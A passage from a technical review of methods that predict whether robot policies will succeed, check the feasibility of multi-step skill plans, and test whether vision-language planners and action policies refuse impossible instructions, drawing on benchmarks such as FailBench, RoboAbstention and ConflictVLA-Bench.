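Two further results count against using these probes to check feasibility. When the researchers replaced the instruction and kept the image, the main probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs. A feasibility check has to give different answers for "pick up the sponge" and "open the drawer" in the same scene. On another benchmark, RobotWin, the probes transferred poorly to new tasks. With features from π0.5's image encoder, R² was 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on new ones. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always predicting the average.

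The probe helped the robot choose movements. On a plate-pushing task, π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of attempts by itself, 33.7% when a program picked at random from 16 candidate movements, and 44.3% when the probe helped with the choice. But the program first tried every candidate in the simulator, and it also used the simulator's reward and any success it observed there, so the gain wasn't due to the probe alone. A real robot can't test its options this way.

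*SAFE* (2025) uses similar features to detect failure during an attempt. At each step, a small network converts the vector from the policy's last layer into a number between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. Another version uses a network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Each attempt needs only one label, success or failure, and training raises the score at every step of a failed attempt and lowers it at every step of a successful one.

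Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks left out of training, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The policy's confidence in its action tokens was a poor predictor, with an AUROC of at most 0.62 for the two policies that produce such tokens. The researchers also tested SAFE on 13 tasks with a real robot arm.

These scores come from complete attempts. In one of the paper's examples, the features of a failing attempt look normal until the robot drops a pot, then resemble those of other failures. A check of only the first image would probably have approved that attempt.

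*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence in success both before execution, using only the first image, and during it. The method first uses successful demonstrations to learn how familiar a situation is. It assigns each training frame a random list of +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the list from the policy's features. If a situation occurs only once, the network can reproduce its list, but if it occurs n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, whose squared entries average 1/n. Outputs far from zero therefore mark unfamiliar situations. A second step uses a small set of successful and failed attempts to convert this familiarity score into a probability of success.

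The method assumes that a policy is more likely to succeed in familiar situations, so it would misjudge a waterlogged sponge that looks dry. The gains that Huang and colleagues report are also for estimates made during execution, so the method remains largely untested as a way to check feasibility before the robot acts.

### Checking each proposed movement

Some systems check each movement after the policy proposes it and before the robot makes it, so only the first check happens before the robot has moved at all.

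*HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) added such a check, the State Verifier, to OpenVLA. The State Verifier is a small network that takes the current image, the proposed action, the current subgoal and a memory as inputs. The system stores images from earlier in the task and uses the one most similar to the present view as the memory. This can show, for example, that the robot has already put the mug in the cabinet. The network was trained on 50,000 steps from recorded attempts, with each step labelled by whether a failure followed within five steps.

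The verifier's AUROC was 0.847 with the memory and 0.791 without it. On long simulated tasks, the full system succeeded in 81.5% of attempts. The success rate fell to 79.2% when the researchers removed only the verifier's memory input, and to 73.1% when they removed the verifier entirely. Memory therefore accounts for 2.3 of the 8.4 percentage points that the verifier adds. The paper's introduction gives the loss as 6.1 points, but that is the verifier's gain without memory.

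Zeng and colleagues also conclude that the learned verifier beats hand-written rules about collisions, reach and grip. Adding only the rules to OpenVLA raised its success rate by 6.8 points, while the verifier's 8.4-point gain comes from a system that could also remember and undo its mistakes. The 1.6-point difference is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

*Pre-VLA* (2026) checks short sequences of actions in the same way. It caught 98% of invalid sequences and wrongly rejected only 4.9% of valid ones, but 28% of its rejections were mistakes. These figures imply that about 11% of the test sequences were invalid. Because most sequences were valid, wrongly rejecting even a small fraction of them accounted for a large share of all rejections.

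A vision-language model can judge a robot's progress on a task if it has learned how the policy fails. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to compare two images and choose the one that shows the task closer to completion. To train it, they ran a policy several times from the same starting scenes and paired frames from successful and failed attempts at the same point in time. They also paired earlier and later frames from successful attempts. On eight simulated tasks, the fine-tuned model chose correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3 without fine-tuning and 50% for guessing.

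Without failures in its training data, the fine-tuned model averaged 88.6% accuracy, but its accuracy on pairs of a success and a failure dropped by 26%. At each replanning step, a video model predicted where several candidate movements would lead, and the fine-tuned model chose among the predicted images. This raised success on real tasks by 11% on average. However, the method always selects one of the candidates, so it cannot reject them all when every one would fail.

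### Evidence against trusting either kind

Vision-language models often misjudge success even after the attempt is over. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing gives 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

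The models were more accurate when success was easy to see. They scored up to 0.95 when success meant that an object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded. More reasoning didn't correct this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the images to the part that showed whether the attempt had succeeded raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 answers but making 160 correct ones wrong.

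*FailBench* does not test prediction, but a model that can't detect whether a peg is in its hole is unlikely to predict from the opening image that the peg will miss by a millimetre. The finding also matters for value functions, because systems such as *RoboFQE* can take their labels from a vision-language model. If that model labelled too many attempts as successes, the learned values would be too high.

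All five specialised failure detectors in the test scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Each also performed worse than the model it was built from. Guardian, for example, scored 0.85 on one set of failures that its own developers had created, the highest of any model, but averaged 0.63 overall. These results are consistent with the gains that Sudhakar and colleagues found, because they tested their fine-tuned model on the kinds of task and failure it had trained on, while *FailBench* changed the robot, the camera and the task.

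Learned values can fail just as badly. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot world models, which predict what will happen if a robot makes a given series of movements. One of them, Cosmos Policy, also outputs a value for the result before the robot moves. The researchers altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran them to see which failed. The model gave failing and successful movements almost the same value, and its average AUROC over four groups of LIBERO tasks was 0.49, about the level of chance.

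In LIBERO-Goal, 79% of the failing sequences scored above 0.5. In LIBERO-10, the group with the longest tasks, only 2.5% of the failing sequences did, but nearly all the successful ones scored below 0.5 too. The researchers explain that a model can predict the outcome from the situation and ignore the action if its training data contains only one action for each situation.

Fine-tuning on the altered movements raised AUROC to 0.74 in LIBERO-Goal and to 0.61 on average, but LIBERO-10 remained at chance. False alarms on successful sequences in LIBERO-Goal also rose from 31% to 38%. On a real arm, a similar repair to a second world model, which predicts video, cut the share of failures that the model depicted as successes from 90% to 33%.

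The useful failures in both this study and Sudhakar's began from the same scene as a success. A model trained on such pairs learns which movements fail in a given scene. A feasibility check has to distinguish scenes where the policy is likely to succeed from scenes where it isn't, so it also needs examples of scenes where the policy nearly always fails.

Two other studies are more favourable to world models. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model trained on both failures and successes generated videos of six policies at work, and GPT-5 judged whether each video ended in success. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. But each rate is an average over 90 sessions, so individual errors can cancel out, and the correlation is weak evidence that the method can predict a single attempt. The recorded movements may also contain information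 about how the real attempt went.

*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) describes a method that predicts the policy's future features, then sets how many of the policy's planned movements to carry out. The predictions matched what followed much better when they were based on the right actions than on swapped ones, so they depended on the action. Adding the prediction step raised the success rate from 84.55% to 94.65%.

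### How the two approaches compare now

The clearest advantage of a prompted vision-language model is that it needs no data from the robot. A learned success model needs attempts with known outcomes, including failures, though the amount can be modest. Zeng and colleagues report that HELM's 50,000 steps take about two hours for each environment, and the real-robot test of SAFE used 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Labels can also come from ordinary work. In the sandwich station, operators took over whenever they thought the robot was going wrong. With those moments added to the training labels, ValueFormer flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%. This result comes from one task, and the takeovers also defined what counted as a mistake.

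Learned models handle new objects better than new tasks. Sudhakar's fine-tuned model was right 91.4% of the time on objects it had not trained on, compared with 93.6% overall. On new tasks, SAFE lost about three points of AUROC but the RobotWin probes failed completely, so an engineer can't assume that a success model will transfer to a new task. A general vision-language model can be asked about any skill that has a name, and *FailBench* found that such models handle a change of robot or camera better than specialised ones.

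The evidence favours models trained on a policy's own attempts for predicting how well that policy will do, including in the test closest to a feasibility check, by Zhang, Xiang and Chen. The advantage can fade as the policy changes. In real-robot experiments, Wu and colleagues used eVTA₀ to guide a policy's training. The policy's success rate ended 8 to 12 percentage points higher when they kept updating eVTA₀ with the latest attempts than when they left it fixed.

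Small learned models are also much faster. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each step, and HELM's verifier adds about 12 milliseconds. ValueFormer took 266 milliseconds for each update until its developers reduced this to about 52. These differences matter when a check runs many times a second, but a robot can usually wait for one answer from a large model before starting a skill that lasts ten seconds.

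Neither approach produces calibrated probabilities by default. HELM's training counts each failure four times as heavily as a non-failure. If the true chance of failure is p, the score that minimises the loss is

4p / (4p + 1 − p),

so a true risk of 20% becomes a score of 0.50, and HELM's threshold of 0.65 corresponds to a risk of about 32%. VLAConf corrects its scores with a simple curve fitted to real outcomes. An engineer could fit the same kind of curve to a vision-language model's probability of "yes", so good calibration depends more on having outcome data than on the type of model.

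A value function returns only a number, while a vision-language model can also give a reason, such as that the sponge isn't on the counter. The reason helps a user decide what to ask for next, but *FailBench* found that long reasoning is no sign of a right answer. The geometric check by Zhang, Xiang and Chen gives a more limited explanation that comes directly from its calculation. It returns the object in the arm's path, which another program can then move.

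## Checking a sequence of skills

Most requests take several skills, and carrying out one can make a later one possible or impossible. SayCan, as Ahn and colleagues describe it, scores every skill from the current scene, runs the highest-scoring one and scores again, so it never estimates whether the robot can complete the whole request. HELM's verifier checks only the next five movements.

Suppose an orange block sits on a green one, a white block stands beside them, and someone asks the robot to put the green block on the white one. The robot can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the shortest plan has four steps.

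| Step | Possible at the start? | Possible when its turn comes? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up orange | Yes | Yes |
| Put orange on the table | No, the gripper is empty | Yes |
| Pick up green | No, orange is on top | Yes |
| Put green on white | No, the gripper is empty | Yes |

A check that tested all four steps against the opening image would reject a good plan, because three of the steps are impossible then. Testing each step only when its turn comes avoids this mistake, but it can approve a feasible step that makes a later one impossible. For example, the robot could put the orange block on the white one instead of on the table. That step is feasible, and so is picking up the green block afterward. The plan would fail the check only at the last step, with the green block in the gripper and the white one covered. The robot can recover from this by taking four extra steps, but it could not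 recover from an early mistake like pouring milk into the wrong bowl.

### Perfect knowledge of one step

*PaLM-E* tests this problem in a simulation with three to five blocks. In one task the robot had to grasp a named block, and in the other it had to stack one block on another. Both could require moving a third block out of the way. SayCan received "oracle" affordances, meaning it was always given the correct answer about which skills were possible at that moment. The PaLM-E versions below trained on 320 solved examples of each task.

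| Planner | Questions about block positions | Questions about whole plans | Grasping task | Stacking task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, perfect one-step affordances | – | – | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| PaLM-E, image encoder trained from scratch | 74.6% | 91.6% | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| PaLM-E, pretrained image encoder | 78.4% | 92.2% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| The same, with web and other robot data | 93.4% | 92.1% | 74.1% | 74.6% |
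| PaLM-E, exact block positions | 95.1% | 93.1% | 55.9% | 49.7% |
| PaLM-E, 3D object encoder | 100.0% | 93.7% | 82.5% | 76.2% |

SayCan solved little more than a third of the tasks because one-step affordances rule out impossible steps but don't identify which possible step helps. If an orange block covers the green one, "pick up green" scores zero, while "pick up orange" and "pick up white" both score one, even though only picking up orange uncovers the green block. SayCan's language model receives no image, so it has little basis for choosing between those two steps.

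The setup mostly favoured PaLM-E. It learned from the 320 examples, which were correct solutions to the same kind of task produced by a conventional planner, while SayCan uses its language model without further training. PaLM-E also received information about the whole scene, and the 3D encoder in its best version had already learned to represent individual objects from images of this environment. SayCan had the advantage of perfect affordances, which no real robot has.

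Training examples and scene information both affected the results. Two versions of PaLM-E did worse than SayCan despite having 320 examples per task, and the version with exact block positions solved only about half the tasks. When the team trained that version on the full dataset of 96,000 scenes, it solved 97.6% and 96.0%. The gap between 38.7% and 82.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much looking ahead helps. A fairer baseline would have given SayCan's language model the same examples and a description of which block was on which.

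### Asking about the whole plan

The table's questions about whole plans extend PaLM-E's one-step question to a sequence of skills. In one example, the question is whether the robot can grasp the blue block, place it on the yellow one and then grasp the yellow one, and the correct answer is "no".

That answer doesn't depend on the image, since the blue block would be covering the yellow one in any scene. Many of the other questions may also be answerable without the image. Scores on these questions ranged from 91.6% to 93.7% in the table, while success on the planning tasks ranged from 14.7% to 82.5%. In a harder test, with six blocks and an unfamiliar way of referring to them, a version without a pretrained language model failed every planning task and every question about positions. It still answered 72.0% of the whole-plan questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the pretrained version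 of the same size. A model can apparently get about 70% by learning which answer is more common or which wordings go with "no". Removing the images, as Sattigeri did for another benchmark, would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on them.

Training on questions helped PaLM-E plan. When the training data contained no questions about the block scenes, the best version's success rate fell from 82.5% to 71.9% on grasping and from 76.2% to 75.1% on stacking. But that data also lacked the questions about colours and positions, so the whole-plan questions may account for little of the difference.

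### Planning through predicted scenes

A value function can score a later step if another model predicts the scene in which that step will start. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a planner for an arm that can pick, place, pull and push. In the paper's main example, a block is out of reach, so the robot has to pick up a hook, pull the block closer, put the hook down, pick up the block and place it on a rack. The arm can grip the hook in many places, but some of those grips leave it unable to reach the block, and checking only whether the arm can pick up the hook would not rule them out.

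Each skill in Text2Motion makes a single decision. Its policy chooses a few parameters, such as where to grip and at what angle, and a programmed motion does the rest. With no later decisions to discount, the Q-value of a choice is simply its probability of success. A dynamics model, a second network for each skill, predicts where every object will be afterward. For a plan of H steps, the planner searches for the parameters a₁ to a_H that maximise

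Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H),

where s₁ is the present scene and the dynamics models predict the others.

Suppose one grip on the hook scores 0.99 for picking it up but 0.10 for the pull that follows, and another scores 0.90 for both. The products are 0.10 and 0.81, so the planner chooses the second grip, even though it is slightly worse for picking up the hook. The planner searches for such combinations with the cross-entropy method, as QT-Opt does for single movements, but it starts from the parameters the policies output and draws 10,000 complete sets of parameters in each of ten rounds.

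The formula and the search come from *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022), which explains why the planner multiplies the scores instead of adding them. A plan with nine steps scored 1 and one scored 0 has a total of 9, and so does a plan with ten steps scored 0.9, but the first is certain to fail and the second has a 35% chance of success.

Lin and colleagues trained the Q-functions on 800,000 simulated attempts per skill, chosen to include many successes and many failures, and precision and recall exceeded 95% for every skill. But they gave the system each object's exact position and size, which are much easier to learn from than a camera image.

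### Rejecting unfamiliar skills

A language model can propose a skill that makes no sense, such as picking up the table. Lin and colleagues found that some of these proposals got high Q-values even though the training data contains no such attempts. They therefore trained an ensemble of eight Q-functions for each skill. The eight scores vary much more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the planner rejects any skill whose score variance exceeds a threshold.

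To set the thresholds, the researchers generated 100,000 invalid examples per skill. The variance on these was about ten times as large as on the training data, so they could set a cut-off between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the skill. Generating the examples took less than an hour because they didn't have to simulate actions that were certain to fail.

Agia and colleagues tested a similar filter, with a different measure of uncertainty, on a task that included blocks stacked, tipped over or placed behind the robot, none of which appeared in training. The filter raised success a good deal. On another task with familiar scenes, where the planner already succeeded 97% of the time, the filter lowered success slightly.

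### Results with the same one-step knowledge

Lin and colleagues compared Text2Motion with two baseline planners, one modelled on SayCan and the other on Inner Monologue, a related system that also gives the language model a description of each new scene. Over six simulated tasks, with ten layouts of each, Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of trials and the baselines in 13%. On the long tasks, the baselines completed 50 to 80% of the subgoals but never succeeded in more than 20% of trials. They made progress until an early choice, such as a bad grip, made a later step impossible.

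This is better evidence for looking ahead than PaLM-E's test, because all the planners used the same skills, Q-functions and rejection rule. The baselines could also retry a failed skill, while Text2Motion had to keep to its sequence. Text2Motion did benefit from a different stopping rule. It derived a goal from the instruction and stopped planning when a predicted scene met it, while the baselines stopped when "stop" scored highest. In a separate test, this made a difference of about ten percentage points, far less than the 69-point gap.

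Text2Motion reports a planning failure instead of acting if no candidate plan reaches the goal in the predicted scenes, or if every candidate includes an unfamiliar skill. But it sets no minimum for the product of the Q-values, so it will run a plan with a poor chance of success if that plan is the best available. In three of the tasks, the text description left out whether a block was within reach. A simpler version of the planner, which added one skill at a time, found a plan in over 90% of the trials of these tasks but succeeded in only 40 to 60%. A minimum for the product might have prevented some of the failures, but the researchers didn't test one.

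### What multiplication assumes

A plan can be unreliable even when each step is reliable, because the steps' chances of success multiply. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. In Text2Motion's tests, the policies succeeded in 99% of picks, 90% of places and 86% of pulls, in scenes where success was possible. The chance that all five steps of the hook plan (pick, pull, place, pick, place) succeed is therefore 0.99 × 0.86 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.68.

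Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that the whole sequence succeeds if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. Agia and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently once the scene and the chosen parameters are known. This holds only if the scene description includes everything that affects more than one step. It usually leaves out a worn gripper or a badly aligned camera, either of which could spoil every grasp in a plan.

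Such links between steps have a limited effect on the success rate of a short plan. Suppose each of three steps fails in 10 runs out of 100. If a worn gripper causes all the failures, they occur in the same 10 runs and the plan succeeds 90 times. If no two failures occur in the same run, 30 runs fail and the plan succeeds 70 times. Multiplying the three success rates gives an estimate of 73 successes, which is near the bottom of that range and so is more likely to be too low than too high. With ten steps, the range widens to between 0 and 90.

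A more serious error is to use success rates measured in the wrong scenes. A robot may pick up a block 90% of the time from the middle of a table but only 60% of the time after a hook has dragged the block against the rack. If the other two skills in the plan each succeed 90% of the time, the whole plan would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.49, but an engineer who used the 90% rate for the pickup would expect 0.73.

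Text2Motion reduces this error by scoring each step in the scene predicted for it, but it predicts only one scene per step. If the pulled block could stop anywhere in a range of a few centimetres, and the next grasp works only near the middle of that range, predicting that the block stops in the middle gives too high a score. The search also favours sequences whose Q-values happen to be too high, because it picks the highest of many uncertain estimates.

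Agia and colleagues compared the product with outcomes in simulation. On two short tasks, with 100 layouts of each, the predicted success rate was close to the actual one. Their planner nearly matched one that tried out its candidates in the simulator, and ran about 10,000 times faster. These were the simplest tasks in their two groups, and a planner that didn't look ahead also did well on them, so the result doesn't establish that the estimates stay accurate over long plans. The researchers also expect difficulty with camera images, because predicted images lose detail over several steps, and in places where people or other robots are moving things.

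### Geometric checks

A robot can finish driving to a shelf and still be unable to reach the toy it has to take next. *FEIJOA* prevents this by checking the reach before the drive. It uses an earlier 3D scan of the room to map where on the floor the robot would hit something. When the language model calls the navigation tool to go to an object, the software samples positions and headings for the base that face the object. It keeps those where the robot's body fits in free space and the object's estimated centre is within reach for the next skill. It then ranks them by how easily the arm can reach the object and how far the robot has to drive. If no position passes, or the robot can't get to the best one, the tool rejects the call and returns the reason.

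The researchers tested the check in two situations, with five trials of each. One was the teddy bear test, with one of three bears within reach. In the other, the robot had to put a measuring tape on a cabinet, and a chair blocked one of two identical cabinets. With the check, the language model switched to a workable target when it needed to, and all ten trials succeeded. Without it, the robot succeeded in one of the five teddy bear trials, about what it would achieve by choosing a bear at random. With so few trials, a difference of five successes to one would arise by chance about one time in 20. Both situations included a reachable target, so they didn't test what the language model does when every target is out of reach.

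The full system completed 35 of 50 varied tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm.

| Skills needed, not counting navigation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| 3–5 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| 6 or more | 10 of 16 (62%) |

Success falls more slowly here than multiplying the success rates of individual skills would predict. If the short tasks took two skills each, their 81% success rate implies about 90% per skill, so six skills would all succeed 53% of the time, compared with the 62% observed on long tasks. The likely reason is that FEIJOA retries, since 17 of the 35 successes followed a failed tool call or check. One retry raises a step's success rate from 90% to 99%, provided that the failure leaves the scene unchanged and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Three such steps would all succeed 97% of the time. With only 16 long tasks, though, the difference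 could be chance.

Physical skills caused 13 of the 15 failures, and the geometric check does little to prevent those. It can establish that the arm reaches a can, but it doesn't estimate how often the gripper drops one. It also assumes that the scan is accurate and that only the robot changes the room. If someone moves a chair after the scan, the check may approve a blocked position or reject a clear one.

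A learned check can account for some of the causes of failure that geometry omits. *Visually Grounded Task and Motion Planning for Mobile Manipulation* (2022) describes a network that takes a top-down image of the place where the robot has to unload an object and scores each possible base position. Each training label recorded whether the robot had succeeded at both the drive and the unloading, so anything that often caused failures from a position could lower that position's score. Because the scores are probabilities, a planner can weigh a higher chance of success against a shorter drive. FEIJOA's check needs no attempts, and an engineer can adapt it to another robot by changing the body's dimensions and the arm's reach. It also gives a reason for each refusal that the language model can act on, while a low score from a network doesn't show whether the chair or the shelf is the problem.

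## Whether current models refuse infeasible instructions

FEIJOA's software layer rejects impossible navigation commands before the robot drives. Many robots have no such layer, so only the planner or the policy can refuse an infeasible request. In recent tests, planners usually accepted these requests unless the prompt listed reasons to refuse. The policies that control the arm almost always moved it anyway.

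### Eight reasons to refuse

Yeke and colleagues tested planners on RoboAbstention, a benchmark from May 2026 that pairs 6,069 instructions with 1,250 images from five datasets. The right response to every instruction is to refuse it or ask a question.

| Category | Example | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 |
| Ambiguous object | Move "the wooden block", with several in view | 420 |
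| Underspecified | "Move that over there" | 1,246 |
| Subjective | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 |
| Physically infeasible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 |
| Contradictory | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 |
| Already done | Turn off a monitor that is off | 957 |

In the visible scene, the robot cannot satisfy a request that refers to a missing object, exceeds physical limits, needs a sense the robot lacks or contradicts itself. These four categories contain 3,204 instructions. Another 1,908 are ambiguous, underspecified or subjective. The robot could carry those out only by guessing what the user wanted, so it should ask. The last 957 describe tasks that are already done. Yeke and colleagues call these false premises, but other papers use that term for any instruction that assumes something the scene contradicts.

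Only 50 instructions in RoboAbstention test physical infeasibility, and all 50 involve an object too large for its container. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe each image as a list of objects with their sizes, states and locations. They then used fixed rules to find problems in the lists and templates to turn each problem into a sentence. The rule for physical infeasibility covered only objects too large for their containers, and it turned up few suitable pairs. No rule covered blocked drawers, objects out of reach or loads too heavy to lift. RoboAbstention therefore mainly tests whether a planner notices that a request is unclear or doesn't fit the scene.

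### How often planners refused

The table gives the share of instructions that four of the six main models refused.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 75.2% | 59.4% | 31.7% | 10.4% |
| Ambiguous object | 6.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Underspecified | 20.5% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Subjective | 31.8% | 30.6% | 60.3% | 16.9% |
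| Physically infeasible | 26.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Missing capability | 44.8% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Contradictory | 36.3% | 26.5% | 16.6% | 29.0% |
| Already done | 28.5% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| All | 39.0% | 26.4% | 16.5% | 12.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most often, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google DeepMind built for robots, refused less than half as often. Some of the instructions the models accepted were only unclear, and a user who asks for "the wooden block" may be happy with any of the wooden blocks. Even on the 3,204 impossible instructions, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 54%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 36%, the robotics model 23% and GPT-5.4 15%.

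GPT-5.4 went ahead with 5,289 instructions, and a smaller model sorted its responses by type. In the largest group, 964 responses, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 430 it made up a target that wasn't in the image. In another 188 it proposed a physical test for something the robot has no sensor for, such as squeezing an object to see if it is soft.

The standard prompt probably lowered all these rates. It asked each model what it would do to complete the task, told it to be "action-oriented", and never mentioned refusing. Similar responses could also be scored differently. GPT-5.4 Mini judged the responses, agreeing with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200. It was told to count a plan to scan the area for a missing mug as a refusal, yet 287 of GPT-5.4's failures were plans to search for an object and then use it. Such a plan may be sensible for a robot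 that can move around, but counting all 287 as correct would raise GPT-5.4's rate only from 12.9% to 17.6%.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini refuse infeasible instructions. It refused 14.2% of them with no reasoning, 14.8% with a little, 11.6% with a medium amount and 9.8% with the most. Its refusal rate for requests involving missing objects fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer may devise a workaround instead of recognising that no valid action exists. Model size made little difference either, with the full, Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4 all refusing between 12% and 15% of the instructions.

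These figures describe models available by May 2026, so they don't cover Gemini Robotics ER 2, and newer models may refuse more often.

### Prompts that list reasons to refuse

Changing the prompt had a far larger effect than changing the model. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, the researchers tried prompts with an explicit policy on when to refuse, with worked examples, and with both.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 Mini |
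|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Refusal policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The refusal policy covered all eight of the benchmark's categories, and the examples included one from each. The results therefore show how well a model applies a list of reasons for refusing when the list matches the test. A real user may ask for something that is impossible for a reason not on the list. There is especially little evidence about physical infeasibility, because a representative subset of 1,000 instructions would contain only about eight of that kind.

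A larger gap is that every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for refusal. A planner that refused everything would score 100%, so the benchmark can't measure false refusals. The jump from 18.2% to 93.6% could mean that the robotics model could already recognise most of these problems and refused once the prompt allowed it, or that the new prompt made it more likely to refuse any instruction. The combined prompt includes one feasible example, picking up a blue sponge beside a sink, but the researchers didn't test how often the models refused feasible instructions. An engineer would need to test the prompt on such instructions before using it.

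### Policies that move whatever the instruction

A planner can refuse in words, but a policy that outputs only movements can refuse only by keeping the arm still. To measure this kind of refusal directly, Jang and colleagues ran each instruction from the same 200 starting scenes with the same random seeds, so a difference between two runs from one scene comes from the instruction.

After every step, a program checked whether the robot had completed any of the kitchen's ten tasks, requested or not. An episode counted as "not started" only if the robot completed nothing, touched nothing and kept its arm within five centimetres of its starting position. The usual measure, success at one designated task, would have missed much of the unrequested activity. With an empty instruction, one version of GR00T completed the designated task in only 6.5% of episodes but completed some task in 63%.

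The instruction controlled which task the robot performed. When the researchers named a different task in the same kitchen, two versions of GR00T completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes, compared with 3% and 5% from the same scenes with no instruction. But neither version ever stayed still when given the impossible instructions, such as "paint the cabinet red" and "eat the cream cheese". When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, the one version tested completed some task in 63.5% of episodes, almost the same as with no instruction.

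All of this took place in one simulated kitchen, and the results for infeasible instructions come from two versions of one model. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes similar behaviour in another simulated task. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed the gripper on nothing.

### Three ways to hold the arm still

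Jang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the policies from starting unrequested tasks. First, they began every instruction with the warning "if no task is given do not move". The warning did not make any policy stay still. Three policies completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on normal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently processed the warning as part of the task description.

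Their second method was a gate, a program that decides once, before the first movement, whether the policy may act. It asks the policy for two short sequences of movements from the same image, one for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction, and measures the distance between them:

d = (1/T) Σ ‖(aₜ − bₜ) / s‖.

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two planned movements at step t, T is the number of steps, and s is the usual spread of each component of the movement. If d is below a threshold, the instruction has hardly changed the plan, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. The policy's plans vary at random even when the instruction stays the same, so the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances between plans for the same instruction.

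In the table, "held still" covers empty, vague ("do something") and meaningless ("xxx") inputs, with the lowest and highest rate among the three.

| Policy | Completed a task with no instruction | Held still with gate | Normal success without gate | Normal success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, public version | 43.5% | 99–100% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 63.0% | 98.5–100% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
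| π0.5 | 94.0% | 66–100% | 96.0% | 73.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 100% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 96–100% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 100% | 92.0% | 87.5% |

The gate worked well for five policies. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of normal instructions and let through 34% of meaningless ones. One of the three tasks the gate blocked most was the one π0.5 usually performs without an instruction. Asking for that task barely changes the planned movement, so the gate has little basis for distinguishing the request from no instruction.

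The researchers didn't test the gate on infeasible instructions. It would probably let many of them through, because it measures whether the words change the robot's first movement, and "paint the cabinet red" could change that movement as easily as "open the drawer".

The third method was further training. In 15% of the training examples, the researchers replaced the instruction with an empty, neutral or random one and set the target to no movement. They trained three copies of the model, differing only in random seed. All three stopped completing tasks on such inputs, and their success rate on normal instructions stayed at 91.5% or more. But tiny movements added up, and in two copies the arm often drifted more than five centimetres. Depending on the input, the arm stayed in place in 87.5 to 100% of episodes for one copy, 25 to 81% for another and 1 to 57% for the third.

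When a task named a missing object, the copies still completed an unrequested task in 66 to 70% of episodes. The new training examples contained no infeasible tasks. They taught the policy to recognise inputs that don't look like instructions, but infeasible instructions look like ordinary ones.

### A failed task is not a refusal

If a robot doesn't finish an infeasible task, it may have stopped on purpose or simply failed. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, separate the two by comparing movements. They altered LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 conflicting ones, in which the instruction contradicted itself, named an absent object, described a false spatial relation or required something physically impossible. They ran eight policies on each and matched every run with a run of the valid task from the same starting state.

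To diagnose failures, Hou and colleagues used only pairs in which the policy had succeeded at the valid task, because failing the altered task isn't evidence of restraint if the policy can't do the valid one. They then measured how much of the usual approach to the original object remained. If the gripper normally moves 30 centimetres closer to the bowl but only 24 under the conflicting instruction, the ratio is 0.8. They also measured how much smaller the movements became.

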